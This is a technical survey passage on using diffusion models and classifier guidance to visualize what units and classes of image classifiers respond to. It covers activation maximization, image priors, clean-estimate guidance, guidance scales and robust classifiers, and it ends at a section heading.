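# Diffusion-model guidance for visualizing what image classifier units and classes respond to

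## How classifier units are visualized, and what a diffusion model adds

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of an image and returns a number for each class it can recognize, such as "bell pepper" or "school bus". People choose its architecture and training photographs, but they don't directly choose what its internal parts learn to respond to, and they can't tell just by reading its millions of parameters. To study this, researchers can use feature visualization, which means constructing images that activate a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible and looking at what appears in them.

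Images constructed this way tend to look like noise, so around 2022 researchers began using diffusion models to keep them realistic. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text descriptions. Diffusion-model guidance changes an image to raise a particular number inside the classifier, while the diffusion model keeps the image close to what it has learned photographs look like.

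### Units, logits and the search for an image

A classifier has layers that each turn the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. A unit is any one scalar output of these layers. It may be a neuron in the last layer before the output, a channel (one filter's responses, averaged over all positions in the image), or a direction in feature space, meaning a fixed weighted sum of many neurons. A unit's activation is its value for a given image. The classifier's raw output for a class is that class's logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

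An image can be optimized to maximize either a class's logit or its softmax probability, but the probability can rise without any new evidence for the class. If three classes have logits 4, 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 84%, and lowering the other two logits to 0 raises it to 96%. This is the usual explanation for why *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports better-looking images from logits than from probabilities, though the paper also suggests that softmax may simply be harder to optimize through. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that an image that maximizes the logit for "hartebeest" will probably also excite "impala", a similar antelope, and may excite it more. This is a reason to use probabilities when the aim is to see what distinguishes a class from similar ones.

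Researchers construct images, rather than search a photo collection for those with the highest activation, mainly because photographs are ambiguous. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, the picture alone does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. The nine photographs with the highest activation may also all show only one of several things the unit responds to. An image built from scratch can in principle include what causes the response and leave out what merely tends to appear with it.

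Activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2009, states the search as an optimization problem. Write $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit or logit on image $x$. The task is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a(x).$$

The standard procedure starts from random pixels. It runs the image through the network, uses backpropagation to compute how $a$ would change with each pixel value, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises $a$, and repeats:

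$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Network training uses the same machinery, except that here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

### Why free pixels produce noise

The procedure produces a high activation but not an image that shows people what the unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on the "bell pepper" logit of CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, and got fine-grained static that the network classified as a bell pepper but no person would. Starting from a photograph instead of random pixels is in a way worse, because the picture hardly changes. A school bus still looks like a school bus, but the network now classifies it as an ostrich. Such a minimally altered image is called an adversarial example.

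Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in activation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little to see, moves the activation by only 0.0001. Gradient ascent changes every number in the direction that raises the activation, so the effects add up to about 15, which for many logits would be enough to change the classification. Photographs practically never contain such a coordinated pattern, so training does little to make the network ignore it.

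The network's construction also matters. Many convolutional networks skip positions as they scan an image (strided convolution) or merge neighbouring values (pooling), and both operations leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient when it passes back to the pixels. Olah and colleagues considered this an important but incomplete explanation for the high-frequency patterns.

The remedy is to restrict the search to images that look natural, and the simplest way of doing so is to subtract a penalty:

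$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - R(x) \,\big].$$

The regularizer $R$ is large for unwanted images. Total variation, a common choice, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalizes static heavily and smooth areas not at all. Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect. Both also suppress edges, which are as sharp as noise but which a unit may respond to.

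Jitter shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step, so the search no longer favors patterns that work only at one exact alignment with the pixel grid. Fourier parameterization represents the image as a sum of waves, with slow waves for broad shapes and fast ones for fine detail. The program adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of individual pixels, after rescaling them so that all frequencies carry equal energy. Each step then changes whole shapes about as readily as fine detail.

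Olah and colleagues combined these tools on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014. At each of 2,560 steps, they padded the image by 16 pixels, jittered it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and jittered it again by up to 8 pixels. The resulting images showed recognizable fur textures, various balls and animal faces. Some units responded to a mixture of things, including one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

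Global structure was still weak. A "bell pepper" image from the methods of that period typically shows several pieces of pepper scattered across the frame. The image alone is not enough to tell whether the network had learned only the shiny green skin and never the whole vegetable, or whether the pieces are a side effect of the search, since adding another patch of skin is an easy way to raise the logit.

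### The same tools on larger classifiers

Most of this toolkit was developed on networks that are small by later standards. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) tried it on ResNet50V2, a 50-layer convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, and on the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another through a mechanism called attention. The Fourier method failed on both, however many random transformations they added.

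They found part of the problem by measuring the frequencies in the images. Using the Fourier method with a ViT as the target, they produced images for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the photo collection on which most of these classifiers train, and averaged the strength of each frequency across the images. The constructed images had far more high-frequency energy than real ImageNet photographs. This excess did not appear with the older networks LeNet and VGG. They also showed the images to six other classifiers. For images that maximized logits of a ResNetV2, these classifiers named the intended class between 20% and 64% of the time, depending on the classifier, so much of what drove the original logit was specific to the ResNetV2.

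Fel and colleagues' experiment with people is the more telling evidence, because the images are meant to inform people. The 174 participants saw visualizations of an output unit, then judged which of two copies of a photograph, each with a different square covered, would activate the unit more. Participants who had seen the Fourier images did not do significantly better than those who had seen no visualization. The experiment covered only output units, and the researchers were comparing the older method with their own. Even so, a visualization explains little if people do no better with it than without it. The older approach is still in use. *SALVE* (2025), a method for finding and editing features inside a network, optimizes pixels with a total variation penalty, a penalty on large pixel values, and random transformations.

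### From penalties to image priors

An image prior is anything that restricts or weights the search towards natural-looking images, and researchers have tried three kinds. The first is a hand-made regularizer, such as total variation, which encodes a rule of thumb. The second uses statistics from real photographs. Some methods compare small patches of the image with patches from a database, while Fel and colleagues' magnitude-constrained optimization fixes the strength of every frequency at its ImageNet average and searches only over how the waves line up. The third and strongest is a generator that has learned from a large image collection what whole images look like. Before diffusion models, this was usually a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from photographs. In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy, Yosinski, Brox and Clune searched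 over the 4,096-number input code of such a generator, with a small penalty on the code, and obtained natural colours and whole objects but limited variety.

Penalties and generators are closer relatives than they look. Maximizing $a(x) - R(x)$ amounts to finding the peak of $\exp(-R(x)) \cdot \exp(a(x))$, and the factor $\exp(-R(x))$ behaves like a probability: it expresses how plausible an image is before the classifier has any influence. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that every regularized visualization already mixes the unit's response with the preferences of a prior. It is often a poor prior. Under total variation, the most plausible image of all is a uniform blank. They would replace it with $p(x)$, the distribution of natural images, and draw samples from

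$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, \exp(\lambda\, a(x)),$$

where the guidance scale $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective pulls against the prior. Sampling also avoids a weakness of peak-finding, which returns a single extreme image that may be quite unlike the images that typically activate the unit.

The choice of $\lambda$ matters a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 99% of natural images lack some feature and produce an activation of 0, 1% contain it and produce an activation of 5, and a noise pattern with prior probability $10^{-12}$ produces an activation of 20.

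| Guidance scale | Photographs without the feature | Photographs with the feature | Noise pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | practically 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 0.02% |
| 2 | practically 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Without guidance, the samples don't depend on the unit. At a guidance scale of 1, they mostly show the unit's feature. At a scale of 2, adversarial noise returns, even with a good prior.

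### How a diffusion model makes an image

Nobody can write down $p(x)$ for photographs, but a diffusion model learns something nearly as useful from examples by being trained to estimate the noise in a noisy picture.

The forward process destroys an image on purpose. Starting from a clean image $x_0$, it adds a little Gaussian noise at each of $T$ steps, with a schedule of small numbers $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_T$ that fixes how much. One can jump to any step $t$ directly:

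$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s),$$

where $\epsilon$ is an image of pure random noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps and let $\beta$ rise evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With that schedule the clean image has a weight of 0.95 and the noise a weight of 0.32 at step 100. At step 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and at step 1,000 the image's weight is down to 0.006.

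Each training iteration mixes a photograph with random noise $\epsilon$ according to the formula, using a random step $t$. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the mixture $x_t$ and the step number and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$. To predict the noise well, the network has to learn what photographs look like, because that is the only way to tell which part of the mixture is noise.

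Rearranging the forward formula gives the one-step clean estimate, the noise-free image that the prediction implies:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The estimate of the clean image is much less reliable at high noise. For example, if a pixel has true value 0.5 and noise 1.2 at step 500, the mixture is $0.28 \times 0.5 + 0.96 \times 1.2 = 1.292$. If the network predicts noise of 1.1 instead of 1.2, the estimate is 0.84 instead of 0.5. The same error at step 100 would shift the estimate by only about 0.03. The quality of the estimate matters for guidance because a classifier trained on clean photographs can use it as input, but could get little information from $x_t$ itself.

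To generate an image, the model starts at step $T$ with pure noise and works backwards. Each reverse step removes a fraction of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise $z$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z,$$

where $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of fresh noise, which is zero at the last step.

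The link back to $p(x)$ is a quantity called the score, which has nothing to do with class scores. It is the gradient of the log-density, $\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)$: the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable fastest. For a single known $x_0$, the density of $x_t$ is a Gaussian around $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0$, and differentiating its logarithm gives exactly $-\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Averaged over all the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$, this becomes

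$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Predicting the noise therefore also gives the direction towards more natural images, up to a scale factor, which makes it possible to combine a diffusion model with a classifier. The gradient of $\log\big[p(x)\exp(\lambda a(x))\big]$ is $\nabla \log p(x) + \lambda \nabla a(x)$. The diffusion model approximates the first term at each noise level, and backpropagation through the classifier gives the second. The first term replaces total variation, which only favours smoothness, and moves the image towards looking like a photograph.

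Early diffusion models were slow. By the account of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, 50,000 tiny images of 32 by 32 pixels took about 20 hours on a graphics card on which a GAN needed less than a minute. Their alternative, DDIM, keeps the trained network and drops the fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

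Each step estimates the clean image and mixes the predicted noise back in at a slightly lower level. DDIM can skip most of the steps, and it produced good images 10 to 50 times faster. It is also deterministic, so the same starting noise always leads to the same image. The final image is then a differentiable function of its inputs, and *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses this to optimize those inputs for an objective based on a classifier's response.

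### Compressed codes and text prompts

Running all these steps on full-size images takes a lot of computation, much of it on detail that nobody notices. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) therefore first train an encoder that compresses an image $x$ into a smaller code $z$, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ that turns the code back into a nearly identical image. The diffusion model then learns to denoise codes, and the decoder runs only once, after the last denoising step. In Stable Diffusion, which follows this design, a 512-by-512 image with three colour values per pixel becomes a 64-by-64 grid with four values per cell, which is 48 times fewer numbers. A classifier takes pixels as input, so its gradient has to pass back through the decoder to reach the code.

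Conditioning specifies what the model should draw. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. These vectors enter the denoising network through cross-attention. The network computes a query vector from each position in the image code, and a key and a value from each text vector. Each position then receives a weighted average of the values, with the largest weights on those whose keys best match its query. The word "beach" can therefore affect some regions more than others.

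On its own, this conditioning is often too weak. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, strengthen it with a trick that begins in training, where they randomly replace the condition $c$ with an empty one, $\varnothing$. A single network thus learns to predict noise both with and without a condition. During generation it does both at every step and exaggerates the difference:

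$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\big].$$

If the prediction for some value is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, a scale of $s = 1$ gives 0.30 and $s = 7.5$ gives 0.95. Higher scales produce images that fit the condition better and vary less.

Classifier-free guidance uses no separate classifier, so the classifier under study has no influence on this step. Ho and Salimans wanted to avoid classifiers partly because following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on it. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, gives a related reason why their method makes better pictures. A classifier may ignore most of an image as long as it gets the label right, whereas a conditional diffusion model has to account for the whole image. Ignoring parts of an image is a defect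 when the goal is to make pictures, but what a classifier ignores is one of the main things to learn when interpreting it, and a diffusion model will fill in those parts regardless.

### Readable images and the source of their content

A diffusion prior probably makes visualizations easier to read. Zhou and colleagues compared methods on 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision model trained without class labels. Human raters scored how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. Images from guided diffusion averaged 2.92 and images from magnitude-constrained optimization averaged 1.92, at similar activations. There were only four raters, and their scores don't show whether the concept they saw was the one the feature responds to.

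Suppose a unit responds only to black and white stripes. An ideal pixel-based visualization would show stripes. A diffusion model might well generate a zebra standing in dry grass, because that is where such stripes tend to occur in photographs. The image would look convincing and activate the unit strongly, so a viewer could easily conclude that the classifier has a zebra detector. The opposite error is also possible, because if a unit responds most strongly to something that photographs never contain, a strong prior will leave it out of the image. Fel and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both concede that requiring natural images can hide such evidence.

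Olah and colleagues warned in 2017 that with learned priors it may be unclear which parts of an image come from the network under study. Fel and colleagues called the two contributions impossible to disentangle, so they avoided generators altogether. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) instead tries to limit the prior's influence by using a diffusion model trained without class labels, so that class-specific features would have to come from the classifier. When such precautions fail, the diffusion model determines the content and the classifier merely scores it highly, a problem called prior dominance. A strong image prior makes the images readable, but it may also add content to which the classifier does not respond, and this content has to be distinguished from the rest.

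## Steering the denoising steps with a classifier's gradient

The most direct way to couple the diffusion model and the classifier is to add the classifier's gradient to each denoising step, a technique called classifier guidance. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) scaled it up to ImageNet in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. They wanted better pictures rather than explanations of the classifier, so some of their choices do not suit interpretation.

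### From Bayes' rule to a shifted mean

An unguided diffusion model draws images from $p(x)$. To draw images of a class $y$, it needs $p(x \mid y)$ instead. At noise level $t$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x_t \mid y) = \frac{p(x_t)\, p(y \mid x_t)}{p(y)}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The term $\log p(y)$ does not depend on the image, so it disappears on differentiation:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

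As before, the noise prediction gives the first term and the classifier gives the second, so the same diffusion model can be used for any class without retraining.

The reverse step draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with some mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$. Guidance should multiply this Gaussian by the classifier's probability, but the product is generally no longer a Gaussian and is hard to sample. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore replace the log-probability near $\mu$ with a straight line:

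$$\log p(y \mid x) \approx \log p(y \mid \mu) + (x-\mu)^\top g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient at $\mu$. Adding this line to the Gaussian's log-density, $-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$, and completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same variance and the mean $\mu + \Sigma g$. The guided step is then

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t),\; \Sigma\big),$$

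where $s$ is the guidance scale. In practice they take the gradient at $x_t$, not at $\mu$.

The linear approximation is accurate if the classifier's log-probability has low curvature, meaning its gradient hardly changes over the region the Gaussian covers. This is plausible with many denoising steps, because each Gaussian is then narrow. It is less plausible for ordinary classifiers, whose gradients tend to change abruptly between nearly identical images.

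DDIM adds no fresh noise, so it has no variance by which to multiply the gradient. Dhariwal and Nichol change the predicted noise instead:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y \mid x_t).$$

This is the same sum of two gradients, converted into units of noise.

### The guidance scale

Bayes' rule gives a scale of $s = 1$ for the classifier's gradient. When Dhariwal and Nichol used this scale with an ImageNet diffusion model trained without labels, the classifier gave the intended classes a probability of around 50%, but the images did not look like those classes. At a scale of 10, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images looked like the intended classes.

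Multiplying the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$ by $s$ is equivalent to replacing the probability with $p(y \mid x)^s$. If the classifier gives one image a probability of 90% and another 50%, guidance favours the first by a factor of 1.8 at a scale of 1, and by a factor of $1.8^{10}$, or about 357, at a scale of 10. Samples therefore concentrate on the images the classifier is most confident about.

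The usual measure of picture quality is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images; lower is better. Raising the scale from 1 to 10 improved the FID from 33.0 to 12.0, but recall, which measures how much of the variety of real photographs the samples cover, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. When the diffusion model also received the class label, the smaller scale gave the better FID, 4.59 against 9.11. The right scale thus depends on both the diffusion model and the classifier, and the scale also affects how much of the image's content comes from each.

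### Ordinary classifiers and noisy images

The derivation assumes a classifier that is accurate on $x_t$, but ordinary classifiers are trained only on clean photographs. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, trained a small network to recognize the binary attribute "female" in celebrity photographs and then tested it on noisy versions. Its accuracy fell to chance within the first 100 of their 400 noise steps. In their schedule, the clean image still has a weight of about 0.88 at step 100 and the noise only 0.48, so the network fails long before the face disappears.

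One remedy is to train a classifier on noisy images, as Dhariwal and Nichol did. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* that this takes more than 200 GPU hours for ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. A bigger problem for interpretation is that the new classifier is not the one under study. Even if the two networks gave every image the same label, their gradients could differ. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) reproduce a proof that a classifier's input gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or training loss.

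Another remedy is to apply the original classifier to the one-step clean estimate $\hat x_0$, so the guidance term becomes $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y \mid \hat x_0(x_t))$. Augustin and colleagues used this method in their work on counterfactuals because they wanted to explain any ImageNet classifier.

A single pixel is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, the noisy value is $x_t = 1$ and the diffusion model predicts noise of 0.5. The clean estimate is

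$$\hat x_0 = \frac{1 - \sqrt{0.75}\times 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25}} = \frac{0.567}{0.5} \approx 1.13.$$

The classifier scores the image made of such estimates. Suppose backpropagation from its log-probability to $x_t$ gives a gradient of 2 for this pixel. With a variance of 0.04 and a guidance scale of 5, the mean shifts by $5 \times 0.04 \times 2 = 0.4$. This shift is twice the standard deviation of the fresh noise added in this step, which is 0.2, and it takes the pixel beyond the narrow region for which the straight-line approximation was meant. At a scale of 1, the shift would be 0.08.

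Ma and colleagues compared classifier inputs on 10,000 generated ImageNet images. Guidance from an ordinary ResNet gave an FID of 8.61 when the classifier saw the noisy images and 7.17 when it saw estimates of the clean images (lower is better). With the same diffusion model, the classifier that Dhariwal and Nichol had trained on noise gave 8.27, so in this test the extra training did not improve on using an ordinary classifier with clean estimates. Using clean estimates takes more memory, because the gradient must pass through the diffusion network as well as the classifier at every step.

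The third remedy is to finish the image before scoring it. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME, which runs all the remaining denoising steps at each step and gives the result to the classifier. Backpropagating through all those steps would need too much memory, so DiME takes the gradient with respect to the finished image and multiplies it by $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, as if the noisy image were a scaled-down copy of the finished image plus fixed noise. In the example above, that factor is 2.

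DiME divides the full process into 200 steps. It starts from a photograph with 60 steps' worth of noise and adds terms that keep the result near the photograph. The nested runs need $60 + 59 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}830$ denoising steps, consistent with the roughly 1,800 per image that Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. Starting from pure noise would take 20,100 steps. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) identifies the nested run as the bottleneck and goes back to a denoised estimate.

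For an image made in 100 steps, the costs compare as follows.

| What the classifier scores | Training beforehand | Runs of the denoising network | Networks the gradient passes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noisy image | A new classifier that knows the noise | 100 | Classifier |
| The one-step clean estimate | None | 100 | Classifier and diffusion model |
| A fully denoised image | None | About 5,050 | Classifier, with DiME's shortcut |

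### The score of an average image

The clean estimate $\hat x_0$ takes little compute to obtain, but it approximates an average of images rather than any one image the diffusion model might produce. Many clean images could lie behind the same noisy one, and a network trained to reduce squared error predicts their average. If half of the possible clean images show a dog and half a cat, the estimate is a blurry overlay of the two.

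A classifier's response to the overlay can differ greatly from its average response to the separate images. Suppose a unit activates at 4 for the dog and 0 for the cat. The average is 2, but the unit might activate at only 0.5 for the overlay, since the overlay contains no clear dog. *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026) calls this difference a Jensen gap. The gap is guaranteed to be zero only if the function being averaged is a straight-line function of the image, which a deep classifier is not.

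Averaging the activations would not be quite right either. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derived what guidance must follow if the finished images are to come from $p(x)\exp(\lambda\,a(x))$. It is the gradient of

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\lambda\, a(x_0)) \,\big|\, x_t\big],$$

where the average runs over the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$. For the dog and the cat at $\lambda = 1$, this is $\log\big((e^4 + e^0)/2\big) \approx 3.33$. The exponential gives more weight to the dog because the target distribution favours images that excite the unit.

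DiME scores one possible finished image at each step, so over many steps it approximates the average score. These images are sharp, but the guidance is still inexact. A classifier trained on noisy images can in principle give exact guidance, but only at a scale of 1, because it learns the average probability of the class over all the possible clean images. Suppose two equally likely clean images have class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A scale of 5 raises their average to the fifth power, which gives 0.03, whereas the exact formula averages the fifth powers and gives 0.30. Kawar and colleagues cite a proof that scales other than 1 do not generally correspond to a valid probability density. Sampling from $p(y \mid x)^s$ is therefore a useful but inexact way to think about guidance.

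Lu and colleagues also trained a network to predict the exact guidance for an arbitrary objective. It performed about as well as ordinary classifier guidance on ImageNet. Using this method for interpretation, however, would require training a new guidance network for every unit.

The gap is widest in the early steps, which settle the layout of the image, and closes as the noise decreases because fewer clean images remain possible. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, suggest that guidance with the clean estimate works more like optimization than like sampling from the intended distribution. They used an ordinary ResNet-50 to guide an ImageNet diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird". The classifier's loss fluctuated at high noise and then fell quickly. It also reached low values in a run that failed to produce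 the bird, so a strong response from the guiding classifier does not prove that the image shows what the class looks like.

### Guiding by a hidden unit

Guidance with the clean estimate does not need a class. To visualize a hidden unit, one can replace the log-probability with the unit's activation:

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + \lambda\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\, a(\hat x_0(x_t)),\; \Sigma\big).$$

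This approximates sampling from $p(x)\exp(\lambda\,a(x))$, with the same averaging error as before. The general technique is called energy guidance, after the physics convention that low-energy states are more probable. Here the energy is $-a(x)$.

Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because an activation, unlike a probability, has no natural scale. With a class probability at $s = 1$, being twice as likely to belong to the class counts exactly as much as being twice as common among photographs. In many networks, a neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights and the constant that feed into such a neuron, and halving the weights that lead out of it, leaves the classifier's answers exactly the same. But the neuron's activation and its gradient double, so the same $\lambda$ gives guidance that is twice as strong.

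Activations also have no upper limit. With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability contains the factor $1-p$, which falls from 0.5 to 0.01 as the classifier's confidence rises from 50% to 99%, so the guidance weakens. Ma and colleagues found that class guidance fades in the later denoising steps, and they corrected this by reweighting the logit relative to the rest of the log-probability. A hidden unit's gradient need not fade, so guidance can keep exaggerating a feature long after it has become recognizable.

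A simple remedy is to divide the gradient by its length, so that only its direction depends on the unit. Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues did this in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, a 2023 study of neurons rather than image classifiers. They used networks trained to predict how neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, respond to pictures. The predicted response of one neuron at a time guided Dhariwal and Nichol's ImageNet diffusion model. Values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 gave images ranging from natural-looking ones to ones that favoured the response.

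For 90 neurons, guided diffusion was compared with pixel-based gradient ascent that blurred the gradient. The important test was whether an image made with one type of predictive network would also produce a high predicted response for the same neuron in another type. Guided diffusion raised the average predicted response from 5.51 to 6.53 for one type and from 4.42 to 5.50 for the other, and took 46 seconds per image instead of 219. The better transfer suggests that the images depended less on the quirks of a single network, although the comparison used only predicted responses, not recordings from monkeys.

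A normalized gradient pushes the sample as strongly where the unit hardly responds and the gradient is mostly noise as it does where the gradient is informative. The samples also no longer follow $p(x)\exp(\lambda\,a(x))$, even approximately, because sampling from that distribution requires the gradient's original length.

### Universal guidance and later variants

Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, used the clean estimate $\hat x_0$ to guide diffusion with any differentiable objective. Their basic method, forward guidance, adds the gradient of a loss on $\hat x_0$ to the predicted noise. They used it with networks that recognize faces, locate objects or compare images with text. The guidance strength they needed varied widely with the objective, so scales are hard to compare across objectives. They used 10 for matching a text with CLIP, 100 for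 object locations, 400 for dividing an image into labelled regions and 20,000 for faces, each multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$.

Forward guidance sometimes produced realistic images that did not meet the objective, and raising the strength made the process unstable. Bansal and colleagues therefore added backward guidance, which first searches for a change $\Delta$ to the clean estimate that lowers the loss and then translates it into a change in the predicted noise:

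$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\Delta.$$

In the earlier example, $\Delta = 0.2$ lowers the predicted noise from 0.5 to about 0.385, and the clean estimate rises from 1.13 to 1.33 as intended. The search for $\Delta$ does not involve the diffusion network, so each step takes less compute. But it is the same unrestricted search over pixels that produces adversarial noise, and only the remaining denoising steps can correct the result. With an object detector and an ImageNet diffusion model, forward guidance alone produced objects of the wrong kind or in the wrong place. Adding backward guidance fixed this in the examples shown.

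Their third component, self-recurrence, adds noise back after a denoising step and repeats the step, typically between 2 and 10 times. This gives the diffusion model more steps in which to satisfy the objective while keeping the image natural, but each repetition adds computation. Ma and colleagues found little benefit in tests with a ResNet as the guide. One, two and three passes gave FIDs of 7.17, 7.06 and 7.14, while their adjustments to the classifier and its guidance gave 5.19 in a single pass.

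Later variants mostly try to smooth the objective. Shen and colleagues average the gradient over randomly altered copies of the clean estimate, much as jitter does in pixel optimization. Training-Free Guidance, a 2024 framework by Ye and colleagues that combines several earlier methods, averages the objective over copies with added noise. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) notes that using fewer copies hardly hurts the results. The benefit may therefore come from the randomness itself rather than an accurate average.

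The choice of diffusion model also matters. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares models that predict the noise, the clean image, or the difference between the two, which it calls velocity. If a noisy image is 10% clean image and 90% noise, an error in the predicted noise becomes nine times as large in the estimate of the clean image, an error in velocity becomes 0.9 times as large, and an error in a directly predicted clean image stays the same.

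One test of this used small networks that differed only in whether they predicted the clean image, the velocity or the noise. The training data lay along two crossed lines in a 512-dimensional space. Under strong guidance, 93.3% of the clean-image predictor's samples landed near the lines, compared with 21.5% for the velocity predictor and 0.5% for the noise predictor.

For a more realistic test, Lee and Lee guided large image models towards 143 bird species and judged the results with a second classifier, so that images that only fooled the guiding classifier were less likely to count as successes. At the same accuracy of about 26.6%, images from the clean-image predictor were closer to real photographs of the target species than those from a noise predictor, with FIDs of 32.9 and 38.1. The two models also differed in other ways, including whether they worked on pixels or compressed codes,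 so this experiment alone doesn't show that the prediction target caused the whole difference.

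## Why guidance needs smooth gradients, and what robust classifiers contribute

Clean estimates make it possible to guide a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier, but the classifier's gradient may still point towards adversarial noise. Augustin and colleagues found this with a Swin transformer, an accurate ImageNet classifier. They added noise to a photograph of a ladybug, then denoised it with guidance towards "weevil", another kind of beetle. The picture hardly changed, yet the classifier gave "weevil" a probability of 99%. A picture of a ringlet butterfly guided towards "monarch" also hardly changed, and the classifier gave "monarch" a probability of 47%.

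The term in the method that keeps the result close to the photograph doesn't explain the failure, because the same method worked with a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. It turned both insects into recognizable members of the target class, with probabilities of 100%.

### Accurate probabilities with useless gradients

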